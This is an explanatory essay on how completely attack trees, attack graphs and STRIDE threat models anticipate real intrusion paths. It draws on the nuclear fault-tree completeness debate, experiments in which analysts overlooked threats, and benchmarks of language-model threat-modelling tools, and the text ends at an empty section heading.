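# Do attack trees and other threat models anticipate the paths real intrusions take?

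## Attack trees, attack graphs and what counts as a missed path

A threat model is a structured account of what an attacker might do to a system, written before any attack. Security teams use threat models to decide which defences to build and which risks to accept. *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, reduces the exercise to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the job was good enough. The answers are usually recorded in a document, which Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, call the primary engineering record of a design's security analysis. It lists the threats the designers anticipated and the defence against each. It can also state which threats they did not try to defend against, such as an attacker with physical access or a malicious administrator.

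An attack path is a sequence of steps that takes an attacker from outside a system to their goal. A threat model helps mainly by leading defenders to block such paths in advance. If the model omits a path, defenders won't build a specific defence against it, though a general measure such as monitoring may still catch the intruder. A threat model should therefore be judged by how often it contained the paths that real intruders later took.

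### Attack trees and attack graphs

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top, broken down into steps joined by AND or OR. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) is the best-known account of the method, but Shostack (2014), in a textbook chapter also called *Attack Trees*, points to a 1998 paper by Salter that had already presented such trees as a full approach to threat modelling. Schneier's example is opening a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or exploit a bad installation. These steps are joined by OR because any one of them is enough. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say it aloud, so those two steps are joined by AND.

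The leaves are the entries that nobody has broken down further. The analyst marks each leaf possible or impossible and works upwards. An OR step is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND step only if all of them are. In Schneier's sample tree, two attacks are possible under these rules, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner for the combination. The analyst can also give each leaf a price, in which case an OR step costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND step costs the sum of its children. People find the leaves by thinking hard, handing the tree to a colleague and thinking again, possibly for months. Schneier concedes that they may still forget an attack.

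An attack graph runs in the other direction, mapping how one foothold leads to the next. Software usually computes it from data about the network, though practitioners used to draw these graphs by hand. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) presents a toolkit that generates them automatically. The program needs a list of machines, a table of which machine can reach which, the trust relations between them, and a library of attacker actions. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, one action requires a vulnerable web server within the attacker's reach and gives the attacker full control of that server.

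The program explores the sequences of actions that the model allows and keeps those that break a stated rule, such as "the intruder never gains full control of the database machine". If L(M) is the set of sequences the model M allows, and P is the set of sequences that satisfy the rule, the attack graph is L(M) \ P, the set of sequences in L(M) that are not in P.

In Sheyner and Wing's example network, the firewall lets an outside attacker reach only the public web server. On the shortest route from there, the attacker scans the database machine through a misconfigured web proxy, exploits a flaw in a chat program on that machine, then uses another flaw to turn an ordinary user's rights into full control. A larger version, with one more machine and several more actions, has 362 states, yet removing one action, the scan through the proxy, cuts every path to the goal. The method is attractive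 because it can find a simple repair that no list of individual flaws would reveal. Sheyner and Wing describe their graphs as exhaustive, which can be true only of attacks that the supplied machines, connections and actions can produce. They warn that an administrator who relies only on an external vulnerability scanner may miss important scenarios.

Software teams often start instead from STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six threat categories, which Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) set out for the company's product groups in *The threats to our products*. The letters stand for spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering with data, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). The analyst first draws a data flow diagram showing outside parties, running processes, data stores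 and the data flows among them. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, describe how the analyst then goes through the diagram element by element, applying all six categories to a process but only spoofing and repudiation to an outside party, and afterwards discards any threat that the team's written assumptions rule out.

### A small tree for a weights file

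Suppose a company wants to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model. The security team draws this tree:

- Goal: obtain a copy of the weights file, by any one of the following (OR)
  - Log in as an administrator, which takes both of these steps (AND)
    - steal an administrator's credentials
    - defeat the second factor, such as a code or a hardware key
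  - Exploit a flaw in the server that holds the file
  - Bribe an employee who can read the file

The team now issues hardware keys and marks the second-factor leaf impossible. It also patches the server and changes the access rules so that no single employee can export the file, which makes bribing one employee useless. An attacker may still steal a password, but the AND step fails without the second factor. If 1 means possible and 0 means impossible, the goal evaluates to (1 AND 0) OR 0 OR 0, which is 0, so in the tree there is no way to get the weights.

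The server also runs an outside supplier's monitoring program, which can read every file on the machine and installs its own updates. An attacker who puts malicious code into the supplier's next update gets the weights without needing a password, an unpatched flaw or an employee. Adding this fourth branch changes the sum to (1 AND 0) OR 0 OR 0 OR 1, which is 1.

The arithmetic was right both times. Adding a branch under an OR can turn "impossible" into "possible" but never the reverse, and it can lower the price of the cheapest attack but never raise it. A tree with a missing branch therefore errs towards comfort. (Whether a team can ever know that no branch is missing is the subject of the next section.)

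Teams tend to leave routes like the supplier's update out of their models when they write down their assumptions. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg named rogue administrators, abuse of trust by a trusted software source, and physical security, but placed them outside the six STRIDE categories as matters that software alone could not completely address. In its current guidance, *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, Microsoft tells teams to challenge such assumptions, such as the belief that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code. It adds that STRIDE may miss important design flaws.

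### Recall, precision and four kinds of miss

Scandariato and colleagues use three counts to define two measures of how well a list of threats matches reality. The counts are correct threats that the analysts listed (true positives, TP), real threats that they overlooked (false negatives, FN) and listed threats that do not apply (false positives, FP).

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real threats that the model listed.
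- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of listed threats that are real.

Before any repairs, there were four real routes to the weights file and the tree listed three of them, so recall was 3/4. If the team had also listed an attack that could not work on this system, precision would also have been 3/4.

A model's recall over all threats can differ widely from its recall over the paths intruders use. If intruders repeat a handful of methods, a model that lists 40 per cent of all threats might still contain nearly every path they take. A model that lists 95 per cent can miss every path used if intruders choose only from the other 5 per cent. For a single breach, recall over used paths shows only whether the model included the path taken.

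The "no" needs dividing further, because a path can go missing in four ways and what cures one does little for another.

An absent path, like the supplier's update above, appears nowhere in the model. The 2011 intrusion at the security company RSA is probably a real case. According to *Attack Surface Analysis* (Woody and Ellison, 2020), the attackers used a flaw in Adobe's Flash viewer to compromise an employee in business services, then moved from account to account until they reached the certificates they wanted. Woody and Ellison think an analysis of the certificate system would most likely have left out a graphics viewer in an unrelated part of the business. Rereading the model will not reveal such a path, so the team needs people and incident histories from outside, and defences such as monitoring that work whichever path the intruder takes.

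Other models include the path only in general terms. Suppose the tree for the weights file had included a leaf called "supply-chain compromise". The leaf would have been correct but too general to act on, because it does not name the monitoring program, the automatic update or the program's right to read every file. The team would still have needed to break it down until each leaf named something a person could block or test.

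A wrongly excluded path is one that the team wrongly declared impossible. In the example, the team marked the second factor as unbeatable because nobody can copy a hardware key. But an intruder could instead phone the help desk, pose as the administrator and ask for a replacement key. More brainstorming would not fix this error, because the leaf is already in the tree with the wrong value. Shostack advises marking blocked nodes and leaving them in the tree, so that readers can see what the team considered. He also suggests that a team may choose to test whether an "impossible" node really is impossible.

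In the remaining case, the team listed the path but then rated it unlikely, accepted the risk or left the repair undone. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, comes close to this. Its attackers entered in 2017 through a flaw in a widely used framework for building Java applications, and Woody and Ellison note that a patch was readily available. They cite no threat model from Equifax, so the classification is an inference from the fact that the flaw was public. Better modelling would have added little. Such a company lacks an owner for each repair, a deadline and the staff to meet it.

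### Two problems in scoring a miss

Anyone who judges a model after a breach already knows which path the intruder took. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgement by giving people a passage about an unfamiliar historical event and asking how probable each of four outcomes was. People who had been told the supposed outcome rated it as more likely, were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them, and overestimated what they would have known without being told. In *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs divide the bias into distorted memory of one's earlier view, belief that the event was objectively likely, and belief that one could have predicted it.

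Hindsight bias is moderate and does not appear in every experiment. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants rated the actual outcome as about 61 per cent likely on average when answering with hindsight, and about 50 per cent when answering as if without it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists two failed replications of Fischhoff's work and one successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but their ratings of how foreseeable the outcome had been went down.

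For breaches, this evidence gives us more reason to distrust people's recollections than to correct them by a fixed amount. An engineer saying afterwards that "we had thought of that" is weak evidence, and a dated document is much better. But whoever reads the document already knows which path the intruder took, and this can affect how they interpret it, especially if the wording is vague.

Loose wording is the other problem. A tree with the single leaf "attacker gains unauthorised access" covers every break-in, so it has perfect recall and precision but is useless. In the RSA case, Woody and Ellison judge that the Flash route was probably outside the certificate system's analysis, but they also place it under "inject unexpected items", a heading in CAPEC, a public dictionary of attack patterns that held 517 entries in May 2020. That heading also covers attacks on database queries. The RSA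 path would therefore count as absent if a reviewer scored by components but as covered if they scored by CAPEC headings.

Researchers who measure coverage face the same difficulty. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) run modelling tools on applications with deliberate, known flaws instead of relying on an expert's reference list, which may have gaps. An expert then marks a flaw as covered if at least one listed threat describes it or the condition that makes it exploitable. Adamov and colleagues acknowledge that this matching still takes an analyst's judgement. Their coverage score also has no penalty for extra threats, so a longer, broader list can raise a tool's score but never lower it.

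*ThreatForest* (2026) describes AI agents that draft attack trees and a panel of AI raters that grades them. A judge built on a different family of models agreed with the panel to within one grade on 97.6 per cent of graded judgements. This suggests that the grading is consistent, but two raters can agree about a tree and both overlook the same missing branch. *ThreatForest* acknowledges this risk and leaves it to human experts to check.

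A stricter test is whether a defender who read the entry before the breach would have known which component to inspect and what to change there. "The monitoring program installs unsigned updates and can read the weights" passes this test, but "supply-chain compromise" fails because it doesn't identify a component or a flaw to fix.

Applying that test requires the threat model as it stood before the breach, but Kohnfelder and Shostack observe that companies have rarely published theirs. The exceptions they collect include SecureDrop (a whistleblower system), Kubernetes (software for running cloud applications), cURL (a download tool) and the contact-tracing design that Apple and Google released during the COVID pandemic. Most of these models describe a product or protocol rather than a company's own network. Kohnfelder and Shostack answer the usual objection, that publication would help attackers,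 by arguing that a threat model that would do so probably reveals a real weakness the maker ought to fix. They also expect the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act to force disclosure from late 2027, because it requires makers of many digital products to include a risk assessment in their technical documentation. Even if they are right, the Act's requirement covers products and would not make a bank or an AI developer release its analysis of its internal systems.

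Investigators can often establish how an intruder got in without learning which threats the victim had written down beforehand. Researchers can measure what a threat model missed when they have a version that predates the attack and a known path or set of flaws to compare with it. Without the earlier model, they have to infer what was missed from the path alone, as Woody and Ellison do for RSA.

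## Why a threat model cannot prove its own completeness

A team can check any attack path listed in its threat model by trying it, but it can't do this for paths it hasn't listed. A successful attack by an unlisted path shows that the list was incomplete, while a year without one shows little, because perhaps nobody tried. To prove the list complete, the team would have to compare it with a fuller list, which might also be missing paths.

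### What an exhaustive attack graph leaves out

Computed attack graphs have the same limit, even though software rather than a person lists the attacks. Sheyner and Wing promise exhaustiveness only for the attack sequences that their model of the network allows. The graph is complete only if the model allows every attack that would work on the real network, and the program cannot check this because the model is its only source of information about the network.

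M may omit much of W. Sheyner and Wing chose the components of their model to cover a wide variety of attacks while keeping it small. They leave out ordinary network traffic, give the intruder only three levels of privilege on a machine, and limit the defender to raising an alarm. In their model, "trust" means only that a user on one machine can log in to another without authentication. A supplier's right to install updates is a different kind of trust, and the graph includes it only if someone thinks to add it.

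In the example network, the intruder has five possible actions, and stealing an administrator's password is not one of them. Password theft is therefore impossible in the model, though nobody chose to rule it out. Logicians call this a closed-world assumption, which treats anything not stated as false. The recommended repairs depend on it too. Blocking the scan through the web proxy cuts every path to the database machine only if the intruder is limited to the actions in the library. Adding another action, such as bribing the database administrator, may create a new path.

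### Branches that assumptions remove

Analysts who work by hand also cut branches before they start, and to some extent they have to, because applying STRIDE to every element of a diagram can produce more threats than anyone has time to study. Teams therefore write down assumptions that rule out whole groups of threats. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, examined 640 such assumptions from 96 models of the same system, a cloud service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Master's students made 91 of the models, and security experts made the other five.

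About 59 per cent of the assumptions excluded threats. The share was 58 per cent among students and 74 per cent among experts, though five experts are too few for a firm comparison. One participant assumed that encryption keys are stored safely, which excludes threats that begin with a stolen key.

Only about 30 per cent of the assumptions included their effect on the list of threats. For example, a reader cannot tell from "Passwords are encrypted" which threats it removes. Van Landuyt and Joosen usually had to infer the effect from the rest of the model. A team that later discovers a false assumption has the same problem, because it cannot easily tell which threats to put back.

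Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible, and 23 of the 91 students had made at least one of these. One such assumption was that delivery reports "only contain information that is useless to attackers", although the reports reveal who has received or read a document. The true error rate may well be higher, since Van Landuyt and Joosen counted only clear cases and could judge only written assumptions. To fit the exercise into two and a half hours, the organisers told participants to skip two of the six STRIDE categories and drew a boundary that let them concentrate on threats from outside the system. Someone who read the finished models without knowing this might conclude that the participants had looked for insider threats and found none.

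Some assumptions also go out of date. A supplier that deserved trust when the team wrote the model may since have changed hands or been hacked. About 17 per cent of the assumptions in the study concerned attackers' abilities or the trustworthiness of employees and outside parties, and fewer than half of those did so explicitly. Van Landuyt and Joosen did not compare the models with real intrusions, so their figures show how much analysts exclude but not how often intruders use it.

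### Why intruders end up in the gaps

A team might list and block 40 of the 50 possible routes to an attacker's goal. If the danger were a random fault, equally likely to follow any route, this would prevent 80 per cent of accidents. But an intruder who can find out which routes are blocked will take one of the other ten, so the team's work only delays them. A model can therefore list most paths and still contain none of those that successful intruders use.

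Real intruders fall somewhere between these extremes. Probing takes time and may set off an alarm. The ten open routes may cost more than the target is worth, in which case the intruder gives up and the model has done its job. Some intruders hardly choose at all and try one known flaw against thousands of companies. (A listed path that nobody repaired is, of course, as open to them as one that nobody thought of.)

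Intruders get in much more often even if only some of them can find the open routes. Suppose a route picked at random has a one-in-five chance of being open, and that of 100 intruders, half pick at random and half learn which routes are open. Ten of the first 50 and all of the second 50 get in, for a total of 60, whereas someone who treated all the intruders as random faults would have expected 20.

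Past frequency is a poor guide to future intrusions for the same reason. A component that has rarely failed in ten years will probably go on failing rarely, but intruders may have ignored a route for that long only because another was easier, and they may switch to it once the easier one is closed.

### The same dispute in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers argued about completeness in the 1970s. Their fault trees have the same AND and OR structure as attack trees but describe equipment failures. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probability of a major reactor accident. Wellock recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen planned to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failures and combine them. The Commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published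 the final *Reactor Safety Study* in October 1975, which estimated the chance of a core melt at about 5 in 100,000 per reactor per year.

In the draft of WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team considered large electrical fires but gave them no probability. Before the final version was published, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. In the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), the team used that fire alone to estimate the risk of a core melt from such fires at about 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year. The team did not regard this as a major contribution, but it was equal to a fifth of the total estimated core-melt risk.

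In 1977 the NRC appointed a group to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it "conceptually impossible" for a fault tree to be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead whether analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They considered an omission significant if including it would at least double the overall risk figure.

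The group could not agree whether the study met this standard. Nobody had found such an omission in the three years since publication, and some members concluded that unknown sequences would at most multiply the risk by a small factor. Others had a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". One member, Frank von Hippel, questioned whether the method could give that much confidence about a system as complex as a power plant.

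Hidden links between components were part of the problem. Lewis and colleagues cite the DC-10 airliner, whose hydraulic lines ran along the structure between the cabin and the baggage compartment. When a baggage door failed, that structure buckled. An analyst who treated the door and the hydraulics as independent would have multiplied two small probabilities, even though one event could disable both.

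The reactor study handled such links badly in at least one place. It put the chance that a single control rod fails at 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). If rods fail independently, the chance that three neighbouring rods all fail is 10⁻¹². If all three fail in one per cent of the cases where one does, it is 10⁻⁶. The study used the geometric mean of these two figures, √(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹. An ordinary average would have given about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Anyone who multiplies probabilities in an attack tree risks a similar underestimate, because an intruder with one administrator's password may be able to switch off several safeguards together.

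The review group's standard is harder to apply to security than to reactor accidents. To show that only small contributions are missing, an analyst needs some idea of how probable the missing events are. Reactor engineers can draw on component records and years of operation. The study did not estimate the probability of sabotage, and Lewis and colleagues agreed with that decision because nobody could do so with any confidence. A security team has the same difficulty with every branch of its attack tree.

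### Estimating the missing paths from two lists

In principle, a company could apply capture-recapture to threat models. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch.

Suppose two teams model the same system independently. Team A lists 30 paths, team B lists 25, and 15 paths appear on both lists. Team A has therefore found 15 of team B's 25 paths, or 60 per cent. If team B's list is a fair sample of all the paths, team A has found about 60 per cent of those too, so the total is about 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together the teams have listed 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 paths, so about 10 are missing.

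The estimate assumes that each list is a fair sample of all the paths. Suppose there are 80 paths, and 30 of them involve suppliers' software or leaks through power use, which neither team has learned to consider. The lists and the estimate of 50 would be unchanged, but the teams would have missed 40 paths instead of 10. If they had drawn their lists of 30 and 25 paths at random from all 80, only about nine paths would have appeared on both (30 × 25 / 80). The lists shared 15 because both teams considered the same familiar kinds of path, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

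Experts are likely to share such blind spots. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, reviewed psychological research for people who assess safety. He argues that an expert who calls a fault tree complete is probably relying on memories of similar trees and their typical omissions, and may not notice an unfamiliar kind of flaw. Two experts who trained on the same incidents will tend to remember the same omissions. Strigini adds that people become expert in this sort of judgement only after seeing the right answers to many past problems. Security teams seldom get that feedback, since they may learn of a missed path only when someone uses it.

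The estimate also depends on how a reviewer decides that two entries describe the same path. A lenient reviewer who finds 20 matches instead of 15 gets an estimated total of 37.5 paths, against 35 listed. The estimated number of missing paths falls from ten to two or three, although neither team has found anything new. The estimate can instead be too high if the teams divide the work, with one studying the network and the other the staff, because their lists will then overlap little. When the two teams are similar, a high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, but they shouldn't rely on a low one to decide that the search is finished.

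### What an incomplete model is good for

Defenders of threat modelling can accept all of this. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, credit Shostack with the method's four questions. The last is whether the work was "a good enough job", which is a lower bar than completeness. On this view, a model helps people put their work in order and state their assumptions so that colleagues can challenge them. Its incompleteness is a defect only if somebody treats the model as a guarantee.

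The reactor study lends them some support. Rasmussen's team did not need a complete tree to trace the largest share of the core-melt risk in one type of reactor to a problem with a check valve, and the affected plants had dealt with the problem by 1978. Lewis and colleagues called the method sound and urged the NRC to use it more widely, above all to decide which risks deserved attention first. They advised against relying on it for absolute probabilities where data were inadequate, and complained that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable.

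This reply is right about what a model can do, but it understates the harm of a missing path, which can also put the work in the wrong order. If the list omits the intruder's cheapest route, the team spends its money on the second cheapest and leaves the first one open. And people do treat models as guarantees, for instance when they approve a system because every route in its tree is marked "impossible". Van Landuyt and Joosen recommend recording the assumption behind each exclusion and the threats it removes, so the team can restore those threats if the assumption fails. That would help with wrongly excluded paths, but not with paths that were never in the model.

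Theory cannot show how many real intrusion paths a threat model misses. A model might contain every path that intruders will ever use, or only half of them, and the people who built it could not tell which from the model alone. Researchers have to measure what is missing, for example by testing whether people notice branches missing from a tree, or by comparing the output of an attack-graph program such as MulVAL with what human attackers do. Such evidence was slow to arrive. According to *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), earlier experiments on threat analysis either were inconclusive on some measures of performance or did not account for differences between analysts.

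## Laboratory experiments on overlooked threats

Experimenters can count the threats a model misses by first deciding which threats the system faces and then comparing the model with that list. Scandariato and colleagues did this with 57 master's students in computer science over three successive years of a university course. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams applied STRIDE to a system for newspaper publishers to produce digital editions, sell advertising in them and deliver them to subscribers. The students attended three two-and-a-half-hour lectures, worked for four hours under supervision and then had about ten days to finish at home.

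The answer key came from the standard book on STRIDE, which sets out typical threats in twelve trees. Two security experts decided which leaves of those trees applied to the publishing system. The instructions were to assume that the system had no logins, logging or encryption, which ruled out some leaves. A team earned credit for a leaf by describing one realistic example anywhere in the system, so a team that noticed eavesdropping on one data flow did not have to repeat the point for the others.

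On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, overlooked 38.7 and reported 4.9 incorrect ones. Mean precision was 0.81 and mean recall 0.36. The teams differed widely, with one finding 53 threats and overlooking 2, and another finding 8 and overlooking 52. Without the best team, mean recall drops to 0.29. (That team also reported the most incorrect threats, 15, but its precision of 0.78 was close to the average.)

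The teams each spent about 25 person-hours on the task, half of that time writing up threats they had already found. Teams that spent longer did not find more correct threats, but with only ten teams, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The students overlooked threats that were listed in the catalogue they had been given and told to use. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and had the impression that the number of entries overwhelmed people. The tree for denial of service has 20 leaves, counting those in other trees it refers to, and teams overlooked almost three times as many threats in that category as they found. An exhaustive analysis would have been impractical. Applying every relevant leaf to every element of the diagram would have produced 214 threats on average, and at the teams' usual pace a single analyst would have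 needed up to 26 working days for the largest diagram.

The recall of 0.36 covers only catalogued threats, because the experts accepted a threat as correct only if they could match it to a leaf in the catalogue. If a team had thought of a malicious update from a supplier and the catalogue had no such leaf, the threat would not have raised recall and might have been counted as incorrect, lowering the team's precision. Recall over all real threats, including uncatalogued ones, was probably lower.

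In the third year, four teams added logins and access controls to the system before analysing it. Their diagrams were about three times as large and they spent nearly three times as long, yet precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions, and only one expert marked their work, but recall can evidently be low even when a system has defences.

The third year also gives some idea of how people do without STRIDE, because the teams had to write security requirements for logins and access rights before using it. All of them neglected logins, although the assignment explicitly asked about them, and assumed the system could tell who its users were. After the STRIDE analysis, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess, sessions that expire and monitoring for suspicious login attempts. By then they had also spent many more hours on the system, so the improvement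 may not be due entirely to STRIDE. Still, using STRIDE can be much better than using no method, even though it leaves out two-thirds of the known threats.

### Attack trees and other methods

Experiments that compare attack trees with other methods have mostly counted the threats people found, without an answer key to show what they missed. Scandariato and colleagues summarise one in which Opdahl and Sindre had 63 students use attack trees and misuse cases (written descriptions of how someone might abuse a function of the system). The students seemed to find more threats with attack trees, but Opdahl and Sindre did not check whether the threats were correct or relevant. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) describes a similar comparison by Karpati and colleagues with industry practitioners. Participants again found more threats with attack trees,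 but the difference was not statistically significant. The longer lists might reflect higher recall or more false alarms.

Changing the details of a method has made little measurable difference either. Analysts can apply STRIDE to each element of a diagram or to each interaction between elements. Mbaka and Tuma compared the two approaches in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) and found no significant difference in precision or in the number of correct threats per hour. Neither measure includes overlooked threats. In a small experiment by Meland and colleagues, seven professionals used two libraries of ready-made threats and found about the same number and the same types with each.

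By comparison, ten student teams using the same method on the same system each found between 8 and 53 correct threats. The studies differ too much to compare exactly, but a security manager would probably gain more by choosing analysts carefully, or by using two teams, than by switching from STRIDE to attack trees.

### Failing to notice a missing branch

The students in the STRIDE study seem not to have known how many threats they had overlooked. Scandariato and colleagues inferred this from conversations at the final exams and from a questionnaire, in which students typically rated drawing the diagram as easy and finding the threats as of normal difficulty. That inference is loose, because someone can find a task easy and still know that the list is unfinished. But teams that rated finding threats as harder tended to find more of them (rank correlation 0.81), which fits the idea that the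 teams that found fewer did not realise how many they had missed.

Psychologists had tested this kind of oversight more directly with fault trees. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Other participants saw the same tree with three named branches removed.

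Students who saw the full tree of reasons for car failure assigned about 8 cases in 100 to "all other problems" and another 39 to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The shorter tree left out those three branches. Because cars would still fail for those reasons, students who saw the shorter tree should have assigned about 47 cases to "all other problems", but they assigned 14.

Experienced mechanics did better but made the same mistake. Judging by the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree, those who saw the shorter one should have assigned about 44 cases to "all other problems", but they assigned about 22. These mechanics knew that ignitions fail, but they gave such causes too little weight because the tree did not mention them.

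This makes it risky to rely on a colleague's approval of an attack tree. The reviewer may know that suppliers' software can carry malicious code and still judge a tree without that branch to be fairly complete. But the experiment did not ask anyone to look for missing branches, and a reviewer asked to do so might do better. The car tree also had a branch for everything else, which reminded people that the list might be incomplete. Attack trees such as the one for the weights file usually have no such reminder.

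Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, which means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition" brings several examples to mind, but "all other problems" brings few. The second is ambiguity, which means that people may file a cause from a missing branch under one of the remaining branches. The third is that people may trust the tree, assuming that whoever drew it included everything important.

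To separate these explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and recorded separately which causes people could think of and which categories they put them in. Availability was a broad source of error, and ambiguity added to it when causes or categories were unclear. Credibility explained none of the underestimate. If the same holds for attack trees, reviewers need something that brings the missing branches to mind, and telling them to be more sceptical of the author will not help much.

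One remedy is to make people list more causes before they judge. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988), Dubé-Rioux and Russo reported that managers who had to generate further causes made a smaller error. But in one experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to name more causes gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who had to name fewer. Producing a long list felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed.

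People who knew little about the subject relied on how easy the search for causes felt, while those who knew more relied on the causes they recalled. The more knowledgeable participants were less biased, though they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches. A security team of generalists may therefore struggle to think of another way in and wrongly conclude that none remain. These findings suggest asking people who know suppliers, hardware or staff procedures to add branches in their own field.

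### Software and language models

Software does not tire partway through a catalogue, so it should avoid the students' main problem. Adamov and colleagues tested this on two deliberately flawed applications. AzureGoat is a cloud application with 7 known flaws, and VulnBank is an imitation online bank with 63, 10 of them in a customer-support feature that uses AI. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of both applications, but not the list of flaws, to two tools. One was Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which works from STRIDE. The other was ThreMoLIA, their own assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and drew on several published lists of threats, including some specific to AI.

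| Tool and input | VulnBank flaws covered (of 63) | Flaws covered in both applications (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 35 | 39 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagrams only | 46 | 53 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documentation | 54 | 61 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more project documentation | 52 | 59 |
| ThreMoLIA, the two previous results merged | 58 | 65 |

(ThreMoLIA covered all seven AzureGoat flaws from the diagrams alone, and the totals count that result each time.)

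Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the AI support feature, probably in part because its old checklist does not mention the new technology. But it also missed 21 other flaws. In AzureGoat these included cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in another visitor's browser. Security teams have known about this type of attack for decades, so even a complete pass through a checklist can miss familiar attacks as well as new ones.

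ThreMoLIA's best score, 65 out of 70, is too high for a fair comparison with Microsoft's tool because it combines two runs with different prompts. Given only the diagrams, ThreMoLIA scored 53, or 76 per cent, against 56 per cent for Microsoft's tool. That is still a clear lead, but the result comes from ThreMoLIA's own developers and covers only two applications, one of which contained nine-tenths of the flaws.

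GPT-5 may also have seen the answers, because both applications are public and people who practise on them discuss the flaws online. Adamov and colleagues renamed the applications to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise them from their structure, an advantage it would not have on a company's private network.

Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms. They relied on a checking step, itself run by a language model, to remove invented threats, and treated the remaining ones as valid even when they matched no known flaw. *ThreatForest* also does not establish how often its agents invent threats or attack steps. Every false alarm takes time away from real threats, and the STRIDE teams were already struggling with the length of the list.

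Language models appear much weaker when their output is judged against threats that people identified. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six such tools with the work of human novices and experts. Both systems analyzed involved biometric authentication, such as unlocking an account with one's face. The tools' threats somewhat resembled those that people had written, but the tools performed poorly, especially at producing the threats that experts had found. The wording of the prompt affected the results about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability.

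The two studies probably disagree because they used different tests. VulnBank's flaws are mostly standard ones found in many public lists, so a model that has learned those lists should do well. Experts add threats that depend on how one particular system works. However, the biometric study used software to match threats by comparing the meaning of sentences, and such software can reject a good threat because of unusual wording or accept a vague one because it sounds right.

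*On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, includes examples of output for a face-recognition system. ChatGPT listed brute-force attacks, in which someone tries one guess after another, and recommended limiting the number of attempts, which is sensible advice for almost any login system. Another tool, STRIDE-GPT, listed an instruction to log all successful and failed login attempts as a threat, although logging is a defence. Verreydt and colleagues argue that a useful description should identify the design flaw, explain why it matters and fit the system under analysis. A tool can cover many paths in general terms without identifying the design flaw or fitting the system.

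Model-written threat models can be hard to judge because they read well. A practitioner writing on the Shostack + Friends Blog called a recent one bad, but "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". This is one person's opinion of one example, but it fits the fault-tree results, in which people shown a tidy but incomplete tree gave too little thought to what was missing.

OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 with newer models since these tests, and these may do better. Combining existing models in better ways may also help. Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026), in *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, had several AI agents imitate a group discussion and found that this could make lists of privacy threats more accurate and complete. For now, it is sensible to use these tools to suggest additional threats, which a person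 then checks against the actual system, because even a tool with mediocre recall can suggest a branch that the human team forgot.

### Students, experts and test systems

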